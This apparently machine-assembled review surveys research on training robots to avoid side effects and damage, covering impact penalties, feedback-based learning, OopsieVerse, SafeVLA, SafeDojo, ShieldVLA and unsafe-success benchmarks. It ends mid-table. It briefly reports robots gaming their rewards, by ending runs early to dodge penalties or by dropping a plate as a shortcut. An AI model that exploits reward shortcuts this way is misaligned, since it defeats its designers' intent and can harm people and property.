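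The researchers counted a run as a success without disturbance if the robot completed the task and all other objects ended up a total of less than about 1 cm from where they started. The best earlier system completed the task in 61.7% of test runs, but did so without disturbance in only 29.8%. A better network and longer training raised the completion rate to 82.7%, but the rate without disturbance rose only to 35.5%. In more than half of the runs where it completed the task, the robot still disturbed other objects, so improving its skill at the task was not enough to prevent side effects.

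They then deducted 15 points for every meter by which the robot increased the total displacement, and gave the points back if it returned the objects. When they added this penalty from the start of training, 16 of 20 training attempts produced robots that completed fewer than 10% of their tasks. These robots usually picked up the object, collected the reward for doing so, and ended the run within about seven steps to avoid the penalty.

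The solution was to train in two stages. The robot first learned the task without a penalty for 20 million simulation steps, then practiced with the penalty for another 25 million.

| Training | Success | Success without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Lagrangian method, starting multiplier 1 | 30.8% | 15.2% |
| Lagrangian method, starting multiplier 15 | 0% | 0% |
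| Two stages | 80.1% | 46.5% |
| Two stages with disturbance prediction | 81.3% | 47.1% |

All the robots in the table had the same total amount of practice, and the figures come from five test scenes with unfamiliar objects. The two-stage method is a clear improvement, but it requires letting the robot knock things over for 20 million steps, which is possible only in a simulator.

The last row adds an auxiliary task in which the robot also had to predict whether its next action would move an object by more than about 1 mm. This sped up early learning. After 20 million steps of training without a penalty, it raised the success rate from 73.3% to 78.3%. By the end of two-stage training, it made little difference.

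The measure compares only the positions of objects at the beginning and end. This lets the robot move a chair out of the way and put it back, and it did something like this in about 5% of test runs. But a mug that cracks without moving would also count as undisturbed. Many of the recorded disturbances were minor. The success rate was around 80% if the researchers allowed up to a meter of total displacement.

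None of these experiments used a physical robot. Published trials of an impact penalty on a real machine are hard to find, though someone may have run one. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) describes a hardware trial of a similar-sounding penalty. The researchers trained a one-legged robot to do front flips and penalized the load on its gears. Without this penalty, the robot completed one flip and broke an ankle gear on its second landing. The penalty reduced the load on the real robot, but it protects the robot's gears, not its surroundings.

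### Learning which changes people mind

A penalty for moving things treats a chair that nobody minds moving the same as a carefully arranged chessboard. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) had agents learn the difference from feedback. They kept the penalty for side effects separate from the task reward and let the user decide how much task performance to give up to avoid them, an amount they call the slack.

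Suppose the fastest way to push a box to its goal takes 20 steps and crosses a rug, and the fastest route that avoids the rug takes 23. The algorithm finds the best plan for the task, forbids every action with a known side effect, and plans again. The difference of 3 steps is the smallest slack that keeps the rug clean. If the user allows only 2 extra steps, the robot looks for the least damaging plan that takes at most 22. If the rug covers the whole floor, no slack is large enough, and the user has to set a value. Slack makes the trade-off easier to understand than λ does. But the method puts the task first, so the researchers restrict it to side effects that are undesirable and not dangerous.

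They tested several kinds of simulated feedback on a box-pushing task and a driving task, each on a grid of 15 by 15 squares:

- Correcting the robot as it worked required the least feedback, but a person would have to watch it constantly.
- Approving or rejecting randomly chosen actions greatly reduced side effects after 500 answers. Real people may find it hard to judge an action without seeing what the robot is trying to do.
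- Demonstrating the task was less reliable. The robot treated every difference between its own plan and the demonstration as harmful, and learned nothing about places the person hadn't visited.

Feedback also failed when the robot's description of the world left out the relevant detail. If the robot couldn't tell a rug from bare floor, people would appear to approve and reject the same action at random. This could easily happen to a robot whose designers gave it only the information it needed for its task.

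Changing the room can work even then. In another box-pushing experiment, researchers gave a simulated helper 24 possible changes, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet or moving a vase into a corner. The helper watched the robot and chose the change with the greatest benefit after subtracting the penalty for making it. Moving the vase carried a penalty of 1 and breaking it a penalty of 5, so preventing one break gave a net benefit of 4. After watching at most five runs, the helper found a change that eliminated the side effects without affecting the robot's route. Learning from 500 pieces of feedback failed in the same test, but the test put that method at a disadvantage because the robot couldn't perceive the relevant surfaces and was allowed no slack in completing its task.

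### Choosing what to ask

People would soon tire of answering thousands of questions. Anand and Saisubramanian therefore had the robot choose both the situations to ask about and the form of the question. It could use seven formats:

- approval or rejection of an action
- approval or rejection, with the severity of any harm
- corrections
- corrections, with the severity of any harm
- a choice between two actions
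- demonstrations, which the robot compares with its own plan
- the direction of the person's gaze

The robot converts the answers into labels and trains a classifier to predict labels for actions the robot hasn't asked about. Harmless actions receive a penalty of 0, mildly harmful ones 5 and severely harmful ones 10. In the three tasks where each step has a penalty of 1, the robot should accept a detour of up to 5 steps to avoid mild harm and up to 10 to avoid severe harm. A plain rejection doesn't indicate how severe the harm is, so the robot treats the action as severely harmful.

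To decide where to ask, the robot groups similar situations, such as those with a vase on carpet and those with a vase on a hard floor. It asks about each group and measures how wrong its earlier predictions were, using

information gain = Σ p · log(p/q)

Here p is the probability of a label according to the feedback, q is the probability the robot had predicted, and the sum runs over the possible labels. Suppose the person says that breaking a vase on a hard floor is severe, and the robot had given this a probability of 0.1. The gain is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. If the robot had predicted the right label for carpet with a probability of 0.9, the gain for carpet is about 0.1. With 20 questions in the next round, the robot would ask 19 about hard floors and one about carpet. The robot chooses the format by considering how informative each one has been, how likely the person is to answer in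 it, and how much effort it takes. It also tries formats it has rarely used.

The researchers tested the method in four simulated domains. A delivery-style robot crossed a city where driving on grass was mildly harmful and driving on grass with puddles was severely harmful. A second robot had to avoid vases. A third, from Safety-Gymnasium, pushed a box past hazard zones and could prevent harm by wrapping it first. The fourth domain was the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. In each domain, the method caused about as much harm as the best alternative, or less.

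Anand and Saisubramanian's figures show that the method noticeably worsened task performance, although they conclude that the effect wasn't substantial. The average cost of completing the task was higher than for a robot that ignored side effects, by 36% in the city, 75% in the vase world and 16% in the box task. Some of this increase was unavoidable, since even a robot that knew every penalty in advance had a 51% higher cost in the vase world.

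Corrections alone also worked well with little feedback, so the main advantage of mixing formats is that nobody has to supervise the robot constantly. Demonstrations were more useful before corrections in the box task but after them in the vase world. In three of the domains, a program stood in for the person, while Freeway used recordings of people playing. The method assumes that answers are immediate and accurate, and the researchers left tests with users for later.

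A correction can also be ambiguous. If someone pulls a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm may also move away from the edge of the table, and the robot can't tell which change mattered. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose keeping the robot's motion fixed while the person rearranges a virtual scene until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the robot can infer that the laptop was the problem.

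In one test, a harmless cup stood next to the laptop. Correcting the robot's arm did not teach any model that only the laptop mattered. Moving the laptop instead let one of the researchers' models learn approximately the right area to avoid. That model received each object's position relative to the gripper. Two others had to work out such relations themselves and avoided too large an area.

In another test, the robot had to stay away from the laptop only when it carried an open cup. An earlier method couldn't represent whether the cup was open, so it learned the same rule for open and closed cups. All the new models learned the difference, and the two that had been overcautious made almost no errors with the closed cup. This test used arm movements rather than scene edits, so the improvement came from giving the robot more information about the objects. The researchers produced all the corrections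 and edits themselves and have not yet studied how other people would choose between moving the arm and moving the laptop.

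## Training household robot policies to avoid damage

Ni and colleagues penalized their simulated arm for moving objects, not for breaking them. Four later projects, OopsieVerse, SafeVLA, SafeDojo and ShieldVLA, train household robots to avoid damage or dangerous contact. Each project uses a different method to score the damage or danger as the robot works.

### A health score for every object

OopsieVerse calculates damage with physical formulas, which Balaji and colleagues added to two existing household simulators. The health score, which starts at 100, applies separately to each rigid part of an object or of the robot, and an object is only as healthy as its most damaged part. At every simulation step, three formulas determine how much health a part loses:

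mechanical damage = k · max(α · F∥ + β · F⊥ − L, 0)

thermal damage = k · max(T − T_hot, T_cold − T, 0)

fluid damage = k · max(c − C, 0)

F∥ is the total contact force along the direction in which the part is accelerating, and is large in an impact. F⊥ is the force perpendicular to that direction, and is large when something squeezes the part without moving it. The weights α and β set how sensitive the part is to each force. T is the temperature, and c is the number of simulated liquid particles touching the part. L, T_hot, T_cold and C are the limits the part tolerates. k sets how fast the part loses health beyond those limits, and differs for each type of damage.

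Suppose the robot slides a box of crackers along a shelf and into a wineglass. The box pushes the glass with 14 N in the direction the glass starts to move and 4 N across it. The researchers gave wineglasses an α of 1, a β of 0.5, a limit of 15 and a k of 100. The load is 1 × 14 + 0.5 × 4 = 16, so the damage is 100 × (16 − 15) = 100 and the glass breaks in a single step. If the 14 N force were 13 N instead, the load would be exactly 15 and the glass would take no damage. The original forces of 14 N and 4 N would produce a load of 4.6 on the cracker box, far below its limit of 200.

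Heat and water usually take longer to cause damage. A robot part has a limit of 40 °C and a k of 1, so at 45 °C it loses 5 points per step. A laptop has a limit of 20 particles of water and a k of 5, so with 24 particles on it, it loses 5 × (24 − 20) = 20 points per step and is ruined after five steps. Only one of the two simulators tracks heat and liquids, so the other can detect only mechanical damage.

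Someone has to set these limits by hand for each type of object, and some look arbitrary. A beer bottle and a wineglass both have a limit of 15, while a wine bottle has a limit of 50. The formulas also don't include the length of a simulation step, so a steady overload would do twice as much damage in a simulator that computed twice as many steps per second. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas are approximations and suggest that AI models could fill in the limits from common sense.

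### Learning from demonstrations and from damage

The researchers first used the health scores to improve imitation learning. People remotely operated a simulated robot in five tasks and recorded 60 or 90 demonstrations of each. In half of the recordings, they could see a live health bar for every tracked object. This helped them notice damage outside the camera's view, such as a wine bottle falling behind furniture. The researchers then trained policies on five versions of the data:

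- all demonstrations
- only those recorded with health bars
- only those recorded without them
- all demonstrations except those in which any object's health fell below 95
- all demonstrations, minus the individual moments that led to damage within the next eight steps

They ran each policy 30 times per task and counted a completion as safe if every object's health stayed above 95. When wiping a countertop, the policy trained on all the data completed the task every time, but safely in only 35% of runs. Across the five tasks, all three ways of using the health scores considerably raised the rate of safe completion, with little loss in overall completion. The two filters don't require anyone to label the recordings, so they are attractive for large collections of demonstrations.

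In the countertop task, the researchers expected the robot to damage itself by pressing too hard. A homeowner would care about that too, but it's a different problem from damage to household objects.

They also trained policies by reinforcement learning, subtracting the damage from the reward:

reward = task reward − w · (mechanical + thermal + fluid damage)

This looks like an impact penalty, with w in the role of λ, but it needs no baseline because moving an object without damaging it carries no penalty. However, the robot loses reward whenever an object is damaged, even if someone else damaged it. In a home, this could give the robot the same incentive to interfere with people as some impact penalties do. The experiments didn't test this because nobody else was in the room.

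| Task | Starting point | Safe completion before, or without the penalty | Safe completion with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving a cereal box | policy trained on demonstrations | 13% | 33% |
| Moving a cup of water | policy trained on 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations | 20% | 100% |
| Placing a plate | no previous training | almost 0% | over 80% |

Without the penalty, the robot in the plate task learned to drop the plate, because that was the fastest way to bring it closer to the counter. In the shelving task, the researchers left the original network unchanged and trained only a second network, which chooses the normally random numbers that the original network turns into motions. So the robot could only select among motions the original network could already produce, which may explain the smaller gain. The cup and plate policies received the exact positions of the gripper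 and the object instead of camera images, so those two tasks were fairly easy tests.

### GR00T and a real arm

Balaji and colleagues also tested GR00T, a VLA model from Nvidia, without training it further for their tasks.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% |
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
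| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Move an item from the counter to the microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |

This standard was stricter than the one in the imitation tests because any damage, however small, disqualified a run. Damage to the robot also counted, and was the only damage the researchers expected in the wood task. GR00T's 4% for the microwave door therefore doesn't mean it seriously damaged the microwave in nearly every run. The paper reports 30 runs per task, but every percentage is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 runs better.

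Measuring safety only in completed runs can also miss damage. When GR00T moved an item to the microwave, all its completed runs were safe, but the average health of the surroundings across all runs was only 29. It must have done most of the damage in the 80% of runs that failed.

In the last experiment, the researchers moved two policies for each of two tasks, shelving a cereal box and pouring water, from the simulator to a physical Franka arm. One policy had learned from demonstrations recorded without health bars. The other had learned from the full collection, minus every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95. Each policy had 10 trials per task. Observers judged safety by eye, looking for toppled fragile objects or water on a laptop.

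| Outcome on the real arm | Without health information | With filtered demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 70% | 75% |
| Completed it safely | 5% | 65% |
| Behaved unsafely | 75% | 15% |

Unsafe behavior fell from 15 of 20 trials to 3 of 20, a relative reduction of 80%. The paper calls this a 60% reduction, but 60 is the drop in percentage points. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a large difference. With so few trials, though, the filtered policy's true rate of unsafe behavior could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because only the safer policy had access to demonstrations recorded with health bars. As in the simpler simulations, the robot received the objects' positions directly, so the trials are weak evidence of how well a robot would do if it had to find a wineglass in a camera image.

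### A budget for unsafe events

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, counted unsafe events instead of calculating physical damage. They started with SPOC, a model that had learned household tasks by imitation in simulation. It controls a wheeled robot with an arm. To provoke as many kinds of unsafe behavior as possible, they drew on 150,000 computer-generated homes and a library of 800,000 objects. The homes contained five types of hazard:

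- **Corners:** the robot gets stuck in a tight space or keeps hitting the walls.
- **Blind spots:** it hits something that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
- **Fragile collections:** it damages delicate items near its target.
- **Critical points:** it makes a precariously placed object fall, even indirectly.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something hazardous, such as a lit stove.

The *SafeVLA* project website describes a robot that was trained without these precautions and told to fetch a bowl. It completed the task, but it also pushed a cooler across the floor, scattered billiard balls and repeatedly hit a drawer with its arm.

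A rule for each hazard turns these events into costs. Some rules apply to a single moment and add a cost of 1 for each step on which the robot breaks them. Others apply to a sequence of events, such as seeing an object, losing sight of it and then hitting it, and add a cost of 1 at the end of the sequence. The researchers framed the training as a constrained MDP and used the Lagrangian method to solve it. They set the cost budget at 20% of the cost of FLaRe, an earlier method that trains the same model for task success alone. FLaRe's cost in the object-finding task was about 11.6 per run, so the budget for that task was about 2.3.

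The table gives the success rate and the average cost per run.

| Training | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| Task reward only (FLaRe) | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| Task reward with a fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
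| Cost budget (SafeVLA) | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Training for success alone made the robot much better at finding and picking up objects, but it also tripled the number of safety violations. SafeVLA had a higher success rate and fewer violations than FLaRe on all three tasks. Its headline 83.58% reduction in violations comes from adding up violations across the three tasks, so it depends mostly on the last one, where FLaRe had the most. Even with the violation budget, the robot averaged about eight violations per run on that task.

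Corners and blind spots accounted for 96% of FLaRe's cost, so most of the reduction came from the robot bumping into walls and furniture less often. The combined cost from fragile collections and critical points, the hazards most like breaking a vase, fell from 0.47 to 0.08 per run, a similar proportional improvement but on far fewer events. Zhang and colleagues report improvement in every category, which is true compared with the imitation-only model. Compared with FLaRe, however, the cost from dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.065, although with numbers this small the difference may be due to chance.

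The hazards in the training homes were essential because a robot can't learn to avoid a kind of accident that never happens during training. Using the same algorithm in simplified one-room scenes without the special hazards raised the cost in the object-finding task from 1.9 to 5.0 and lowered success from 86.5% to 64.5%.

The safer behavior carried over only partly when the researchers changed the rooms' colors, lighting, materials, or all three. In the object-finding task, the cost rose to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the training budget but far below FLaRe's cost in ordinary rooms. On practically impossible tasks, the robot's cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, which kept colliding with things as it attempted them.

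The researchers also used GPT-4 to propose five new types of violation, such as knocking over any object or repeatedly hitting a door. The combined violation score for these was 0.5 for SafeVLA and 11.1 for FLaRe, where lower is better. This is weak evidence that SafeVLA avoids new kinds of accident, because the original rules already covered at least 95% of the events in each new category.

The original rules count every violation equally, so nudging a wall is as bad as knocking a knife off a counter. Zhang and colleagues chose this for simplicity, since the severity of an accident depends on its setting. They say the method could weight violations differently. They also ran the policy on a physical two-armed robot and reported that it avoided obstacles, but gave no success or violation rates.

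Hu and colleagues object that this kind of training makes safety a soft objective. After training, nothing checks the robot's actions against a boundary, so its behavior depends entirely on what the network has learned.

### Collisions in a world model

A robot that learns by trial and error in a simulator needs an accurate copy of the objects and their physics. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator for this stage with a world model, a learned program that predicts the results of an action. Its world model is a video generator that takes the current image, the instruction and the robot's next eight actions, and generates the next eight frames. The robot can therefore practice in generated video, where collisions cause no real damage.

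The world model still has to learn what collisions look like. For each group of four tasks, the researchers used 1,500 runs recorded in an ordinary simulator, half of which contained a collision. They trained two more networks on such recordings, one to detect from a frame whether the task is complete and the other to predict the probability that the robot will touch an obstacle during each of the next eight steps.

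The cost of an imagined run is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. If the probability is 0.9 on four steps and zero on the other 236, the cost is 4 × 0.9 / 16 = 0.225, just above the budget of 0.2. Averaging over all 240 steps would give only 0.015, making a brief collision look negligible.

For each starting scene, the algorithm generates 16 runs and scores each one against the rest:

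score = (r − average r) / spread of r − η · (c − average c) / spread of c

Here r is the task reward, c is the cost, η is again an adjustable Lagrange multiplier, and the spread is the standard deviation among the 16 runs. The robot becomes more likely to repeat actions from runs with positive scores.

The multiplier η started at 0.2, so a run that was one standard deviation better than average at the task and one standard deviation more dangerous still scored 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the robot learned to do more of it. The multiplier could correct this over a long training period, but there were only 20 to 100 updates, so the starting value mattered a lot. On one task, 58% of runs were safe successes with a starting value of 0.2, but only 38% with 0.1 and 26% with 0.6. The designer therefore still had to choose a weight, which a cost budget is supposed to make unnecessary.

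The researchers compared several training methods on the same VLA model. They trained in simulation with obstacles near the target, and also tested with obstacles farther away along the robot's path. They ran real-world tests on Franka arms with a box in the way, using five tasks with 10 trials each. Each cell in the table gives the success rate, followed by the rate of success without touching the obstacle.

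| Training | Familiar obstacle positions | New obstacle positions | Real arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52.1%, 39.0% | 52.1%, 43.4% | 20%, 10% |
| SafeVLA's method | 54.3%, 45.0% | 56.5%, 49.5% | 40%, 36% |
| World model without a safety cost (WoVR) | 50.6%, 37.6% | 50.1%, 44.0% | 66%, 22% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5%, 53.3% | 57.0%, 49.6% | 76%, 70% |

SafeDojo clearly did better than SafeVLA's method with familiar obstacle positions, but the two were nearly tied with new ones. On the real arms, SafeDojo had 35 safe successes in 50 trials, compared with 18 for SafeVLA's method. WoVR, in the third row of the table, practices in a world model without a safety cost. It greatly improved success on the real arms, but the robot still hit the box in two thirds of its successful trials. The safety cost therefore seems to have made SafeDojo's successes safer, although WoVR and SafeDojo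 also differ in other ways.

The method used no real-world collisions. To adapt it to the real arms, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. In simulation, it used 750 recorded collision runs for a group of tasks, fewer than the 4,282 unsafe runs one policy went through when trained with SafeVLA's method.

Meeting the budget in imagination doesn't guarantee safety outside it. At the end of training on one task, the average imagined cost was 0.101, about half the budget, but the robot still hit the obstacle in 28% of runs when the researchers tested that policy in the ordinary simulator. Both results are possible because the budget applies to predicted contact probabilities, not to the share of runs with a collision. *SafeDojo* warns that the imagined cost doesn't establish compliance with a cost limit in use.

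Given one step with contact and one without, the contact predictor assigned the higher probability to the step with contact in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the group of tasks. But it learned only whether the robot touched an obstacle, not how hard. A gentle brush therefore counts as much as a blow, and crushing the bowl that the robot is supposed to carry doesn't count at all. Errors in the imagined video can also build up from one group of eight frames to the next, which makes both the rewards and the contact predictions less reliable in long tasks.

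### Reward in safe states, recovery near danger

Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue in *ShieldVLA* that subtracting a safety penalty from the task reward creates a constant conflict between safety and the task. In their method, the robot learns only from the task reward while it can still stay safe, and switches to learning only how to get back to safety when it is near danger.

The decision comes from a network that estimates the worst safety margin the robot will face from now on, an idea taken from reachability analysis. The margin ℓ is positive in safe situations and negative in unsafe ones. The estimate for action a in situation o is

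Q(o, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(o) + γ · min(ℓ(o), best Q at the next step)

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the current margin is 0.5. If the robot swings its arm left, the best Q at the next step is −0.2, because the arm will be moving too fast to avoid a vase. The estimate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × (−0.2) = −0.193, so the robot learns to choose a safer action even though nothing is wrong yet. If it swings its arm right and the best next Q is 0.3, the estimate is 0.302. This is above the threshold of 0.05 used in the household tasks, so only the task reward counts.

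The margin comes from a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images. It rates each camera frame on several questions, such as whether the robot has disturbed a fragile object. In the household tasks, the five questions correspond to SafeVLA's hazards and have weights that add up to 19. For example, if a frame has a rating of 1 for a fully disturbed collection of fragile items, with weight 4, and 0.6 for a slightly shifted precarious object, with weight 5, its severity is 1 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. A simple statistical model then converts severities into margins, using one label per run that records whether anything unsafe happened, so nobody has to label individual frames.

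Tayal and Nambi tested the method in five simulated environments, two of them from SafeVLA's benchmark. They counted a run as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violations.

| Environment | Safe success, SafeVLA | Safe success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car among obstacles | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 | 51% |
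| Wheeled robot in a walled arena | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 | 53% |
| Household navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 | 21% |
| Household fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 | 39% |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 | 74% |

The paper reports that ShieldVLA reduces cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA, but the figures in its results table average about 47%. The average is 57% only if ShieldVLA's cost in the car environment is zero, as one sentence in the paper states, rather than 1.30, as in the table. In the two household environments, the average reduction was 30%. The reported gain of 13 percentage points in safe success matches the table.

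The researchers repeated ShieldVLA's training three times in each environment. In household navigation, its cost had a standard deviation of 0.23 and was 0.38 lower than SafeVLA's, so that result is less certain than the others. With different colors and lighting in the same environment, however, SafeVLA's cost rose to 3.27 and ShieldVLA's fell to 0.77. Tayal and Nambi suggest that their safety network becomes more cautious when a scene looks unfamiliar. But the finished robot doesn't use that network, so any extra caution must come from what the policy has learned.

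An experiment with the wheeled robot supports their main argument. When they used the same safety network as an ordinary penalty that could apply alongside the reward, safe success fell from 54% to 33% and the cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80.

The weakest part is the image rating. In household navigation, a randomly chosen frame from an unsafe run received a worse rating than one from a safe run only 55% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. This test is somewhat unfair, since most frames in an unsafe run may show nothing dangerous. But for the wheeled robot, where the true distances were available, the best version still reached only 61% on frames shortly before contact. Such a noisy signal was surprisingly helpful, possibly because the safety network averages out many errors over hundreds of thousands of frames. Averaging would reduce random errors, but it wouldn't help if the model consistently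 failed to detect glass.

### When the damage signal is wrong

Most of these methods made robots safer without making them less successful, unlike many of the impact penalties in smaller simulations. One reason is that most of them started with a policy that could already attempt the task. Starting that way also worked for Ni and colleagues. Another reason is that collisions often interfere with these tasks. SafeDojo notes that bumping into an obstacle can block the arm, loosen its grip or move the target. Safety and success may conflict more in tasks where the quick method causes damage, such as dropping the plate onto the counter.

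| Method | Source of the damage signal | Task success | Main risk if the signal is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OopsieVerse | physical formulas with limits set by hand | 70% to 75% on a real arm | the robot learns to use forces that real objects can't withstand |
| SafeVLA | rules applied to events in a simulator | 78% to 81%, averaged over three tasks, compared with FLaRe | harm outside the five categories costs nothing |
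| SafeDojo | a network trained on simulated contacts | 52% to 65% with familiar obstacle positions | an imagined near miss is a collision in reality |
| ShieldVLA | an AI model's ratings of camera images | safe success 13 points higher than SafeVLA's | in a dangerous state that looks safe, only the task reward counts |

A damage limit that is set too high can let a robot learn to be too rough. Suppose a real vase breaks at a load of 20, but OopsieVerse sets its limit at 30. A robot can press on vases with a load of 25 throughout training without penalty, so it has no incentive to be gentler. If the limit is too low, the robot is more careful than necessary and may stop doing the task. Something similar happened when Tayal and Nambi replaced the image ratings with a simple signal for collision or no collision. The wheeled robot's cost fell from 6.90 to 2.80, but its rate of safe success also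 fell, from 54% to 31%.

ShieldVLA is the most vulnerable to a signal that misses danger. With an ordinary penalty, a robot that slightly underestimates a risk still loses some reward, but ShieldVLA's robot loses nothing as long as the estimate stays above the threshold. In SafeDojo, the world model and the contact predictor learned from the same recordings, so both could fail to predict an accident that the recordings don't include.

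Testing a policy with a different measure from the one used in training can reveal such errors. ShieldVLA passed such a test in the household environments, where it learned from image ratings but had its cost measured by the simulator's own rules. OopsieVerse and SafeDojo include trials on real robot arms, whereas SafeVLA's published figures come only from simulation, mostly under the same rules used in training. Running SafeVLA's policy in OopsieVerse would show whether a robot that has learned to avoid collisions also breaks fewer glasses.

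## How often robots finish the task and still cause damage

Several recent benchmarks measure how often robots achieve an unsafe success, meaning they complete the task but break a safety condition on the way or leave a hazard behind.

### Four rates

In SafeStage, Luo and colleagues report four rates:

- success rate: the share of runs that complete the task, safely or not
- violation rate: the share that break the safety condition, whether or not they complete the task
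- safe success rate: the share that complete the task without a violation
- unsafe success rate: the share that complete the task with a violation

Suppose a robot tries ten times to put a can on a plate. It succeeds four times, but knocks over a bottle in three of those runs and in four of the six failed runs. Its success rate is 40% and its violation rate is 70%. The success rate is made up of a 10% safe success rate and a 30% unsafe success rate, so three quarters of the successes were unsafe.

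SafeStage consists of 97 tasks for a simulated Franka arm. Each task has at least one safe solution and at least one direct but unsafe one. In 27 tasks, the hazard exists before the robot moves anything. For example, the robot has to fetch a Rubik's cube that is holding up a smartphone and a can. In 40 tasks, the hazard arises during the movement, such as when the robot carries a dumbbell past a pair of glasses. In the other 30, the robot can leave a hazard behind, such as a bottle too close to the edge of a shelf. SafeStage checks one safety condition per task, so a single bad decision doesn't count several times.

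Four policies attempted the tasks without being trained for them: π0.5, GR00T N1.7, DreamZero and Cosmos3 Nano Policy. Each policy tried every task 30 times with each of three versions of the instruction, for almost 35,000 runs in total. The table shows the results for the ordinary instruction.

| When the hazard arises | Success | Safe success | Unsafe share of successes | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
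| Before the action | 30.5% | 3.8% | 87% | 91.8% |
| During the action | 34.8% | 17.1% | 51% | 67.9% |
| After the action | 35.2% | 5.6% | 84% | 52.1% |
| All tasks | 33.74% | 9.84% | 71% | 69.7% |

The robots had the most trouble with hazards that were there from the start. In about nine runs out of ten, they moved the object without first making the scene safe. Failed runs were no safer than successful ones, since about 69% of them also broke the safety condition.

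Cosmos3 was the most capable policy, with a success rate of 52.2% and a safe success rate of 15.1%, compared with 10.6% and 2.2% for GR00T. The share of successes that were unsafe varied much less across policies, from about 65% for DreamZero to 79% for GR00T.

Luo and colleagues designed every task so that a direct approach would be unsafe, so the overall figure of 71% is not an estimate for ordinary chores. It does show that these policies rarely detect such hazards, or rarely act on the ones they detect.

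A program labeled each run safe or unsafe using simulator data on object positions, contacts and speeds that the policies could not access. To check the program, people watched videos of 240 runs, 80 for each type of hazard, and labeled them without seeing its output. They agreed with 95.8% of its "unsafe" labels, and the program had flagged 98.8% of the runs they considered unsafe. These percentages imply nine disagreements in 240 runs. However, the reviewers judged each run against the same safety condition as the program, so the check doesn't show whether that condition covered all the damage. Luo and colleagues also note that brief contacts are hard to see on video.

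### Warnings in the instruction

The other two versions of the instruction tested whether a robot behaves more safely when told to. One added a general request to complete the task safely, and the other described the hazard. In the task where a coffee can holds up a bottle, the description of the hazard included an instruction not to move the can until the bottle was somewhere safe.

| Instruction | Success | Safe success | Unsafe share of successes |
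|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.7% | 9.8% | 71% |
| With a general safety reminder | 33.7% | 10.1% | 70% |
| With a specific warning | 22.0% | 5.9% | 73% |

The general reminder made almost no difference. The specific warning lowered the success rate by about a third and the safe success rate by 40%. It reduced violations after placement from 52.1% to 45.7%, but violations during movement rose from 67.9% to 77.9%.

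It is unclear why a warning would make movement more dangerous. The longer wording may have differed too much from the instructions in the training data, or mentioning a fragile object may have drawn the arm toward it. Retraining might help, since π0.5 learned to follow prohibitions in household tasks after researchers trained it on them.

### Collisions on the way to a destination

Robots that only drive through a home can also complete their task unsafely. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) presents VLN-SAFE, a benchmark for agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings, such as to go downstairs, turn left and stop by the kitchen table. An agent succeeds if it stops within 3 m of the goal.

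The researchers tested six published agents on 1,839 routes. Depending on the agent, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful runs included at least one collision. OmniNav had both the highest success rate, 67.5%, and the highest share of successful runs with a collision. On a second set of longer routes, almost 80% of successful runs included a collision for both agents tested. The first collision typically came between a third and halfway through the run, well before the agent reached its goal.

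Published results commonly rely on a simulator setting that lets an agent slide along an obstacle after hitting it. A real robot that drove into a sofa might get stuck. When Pham and colleagues turned sliding off, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, and OmniNav's dropped to 31.4%. Of the papers they surveyed that report standard results, only three state whether sliding was on.

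The measured rate of unsafe successes also depends on how collisions are detected. Some researchers infer a collision when the robot tries to move forward but stays where it is. With sliding on, this method missed 78% to 88% of the runs that included a collision. Under this method, 6.4% of the successes of an agent called ETP-R1 would have counted as unsafe, instead of 41.7%.

Many of the collisions were avoidable. The researchers added a simple guard that blocked forward steps likely to hit something. With sliding on, the guard raised the share of runs that succeeded without a collision by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points and left overall success essentially unchanged.

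In this benchmark, a collision means only that the simulator shortened a step that would have taken the agent outside the area where it can move. The simulator did not record force, so brushing a door frame counts as much as ramming a glass cabinet.

### Clutter and badly placed objects

In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) studied robot arms working at cluttered tables. They generated 6,000 simulated scenes with 1 to 12 unrelated household objects in random positions. They left some space around the target and discarded scenes in which other objects hid more than half of it. Any contact with an unrelated object counted as a collision. The table shows the three policies they tested on every task.

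| Policy | Success without added clutter | Success with clutter | Success with clutter and no collision |
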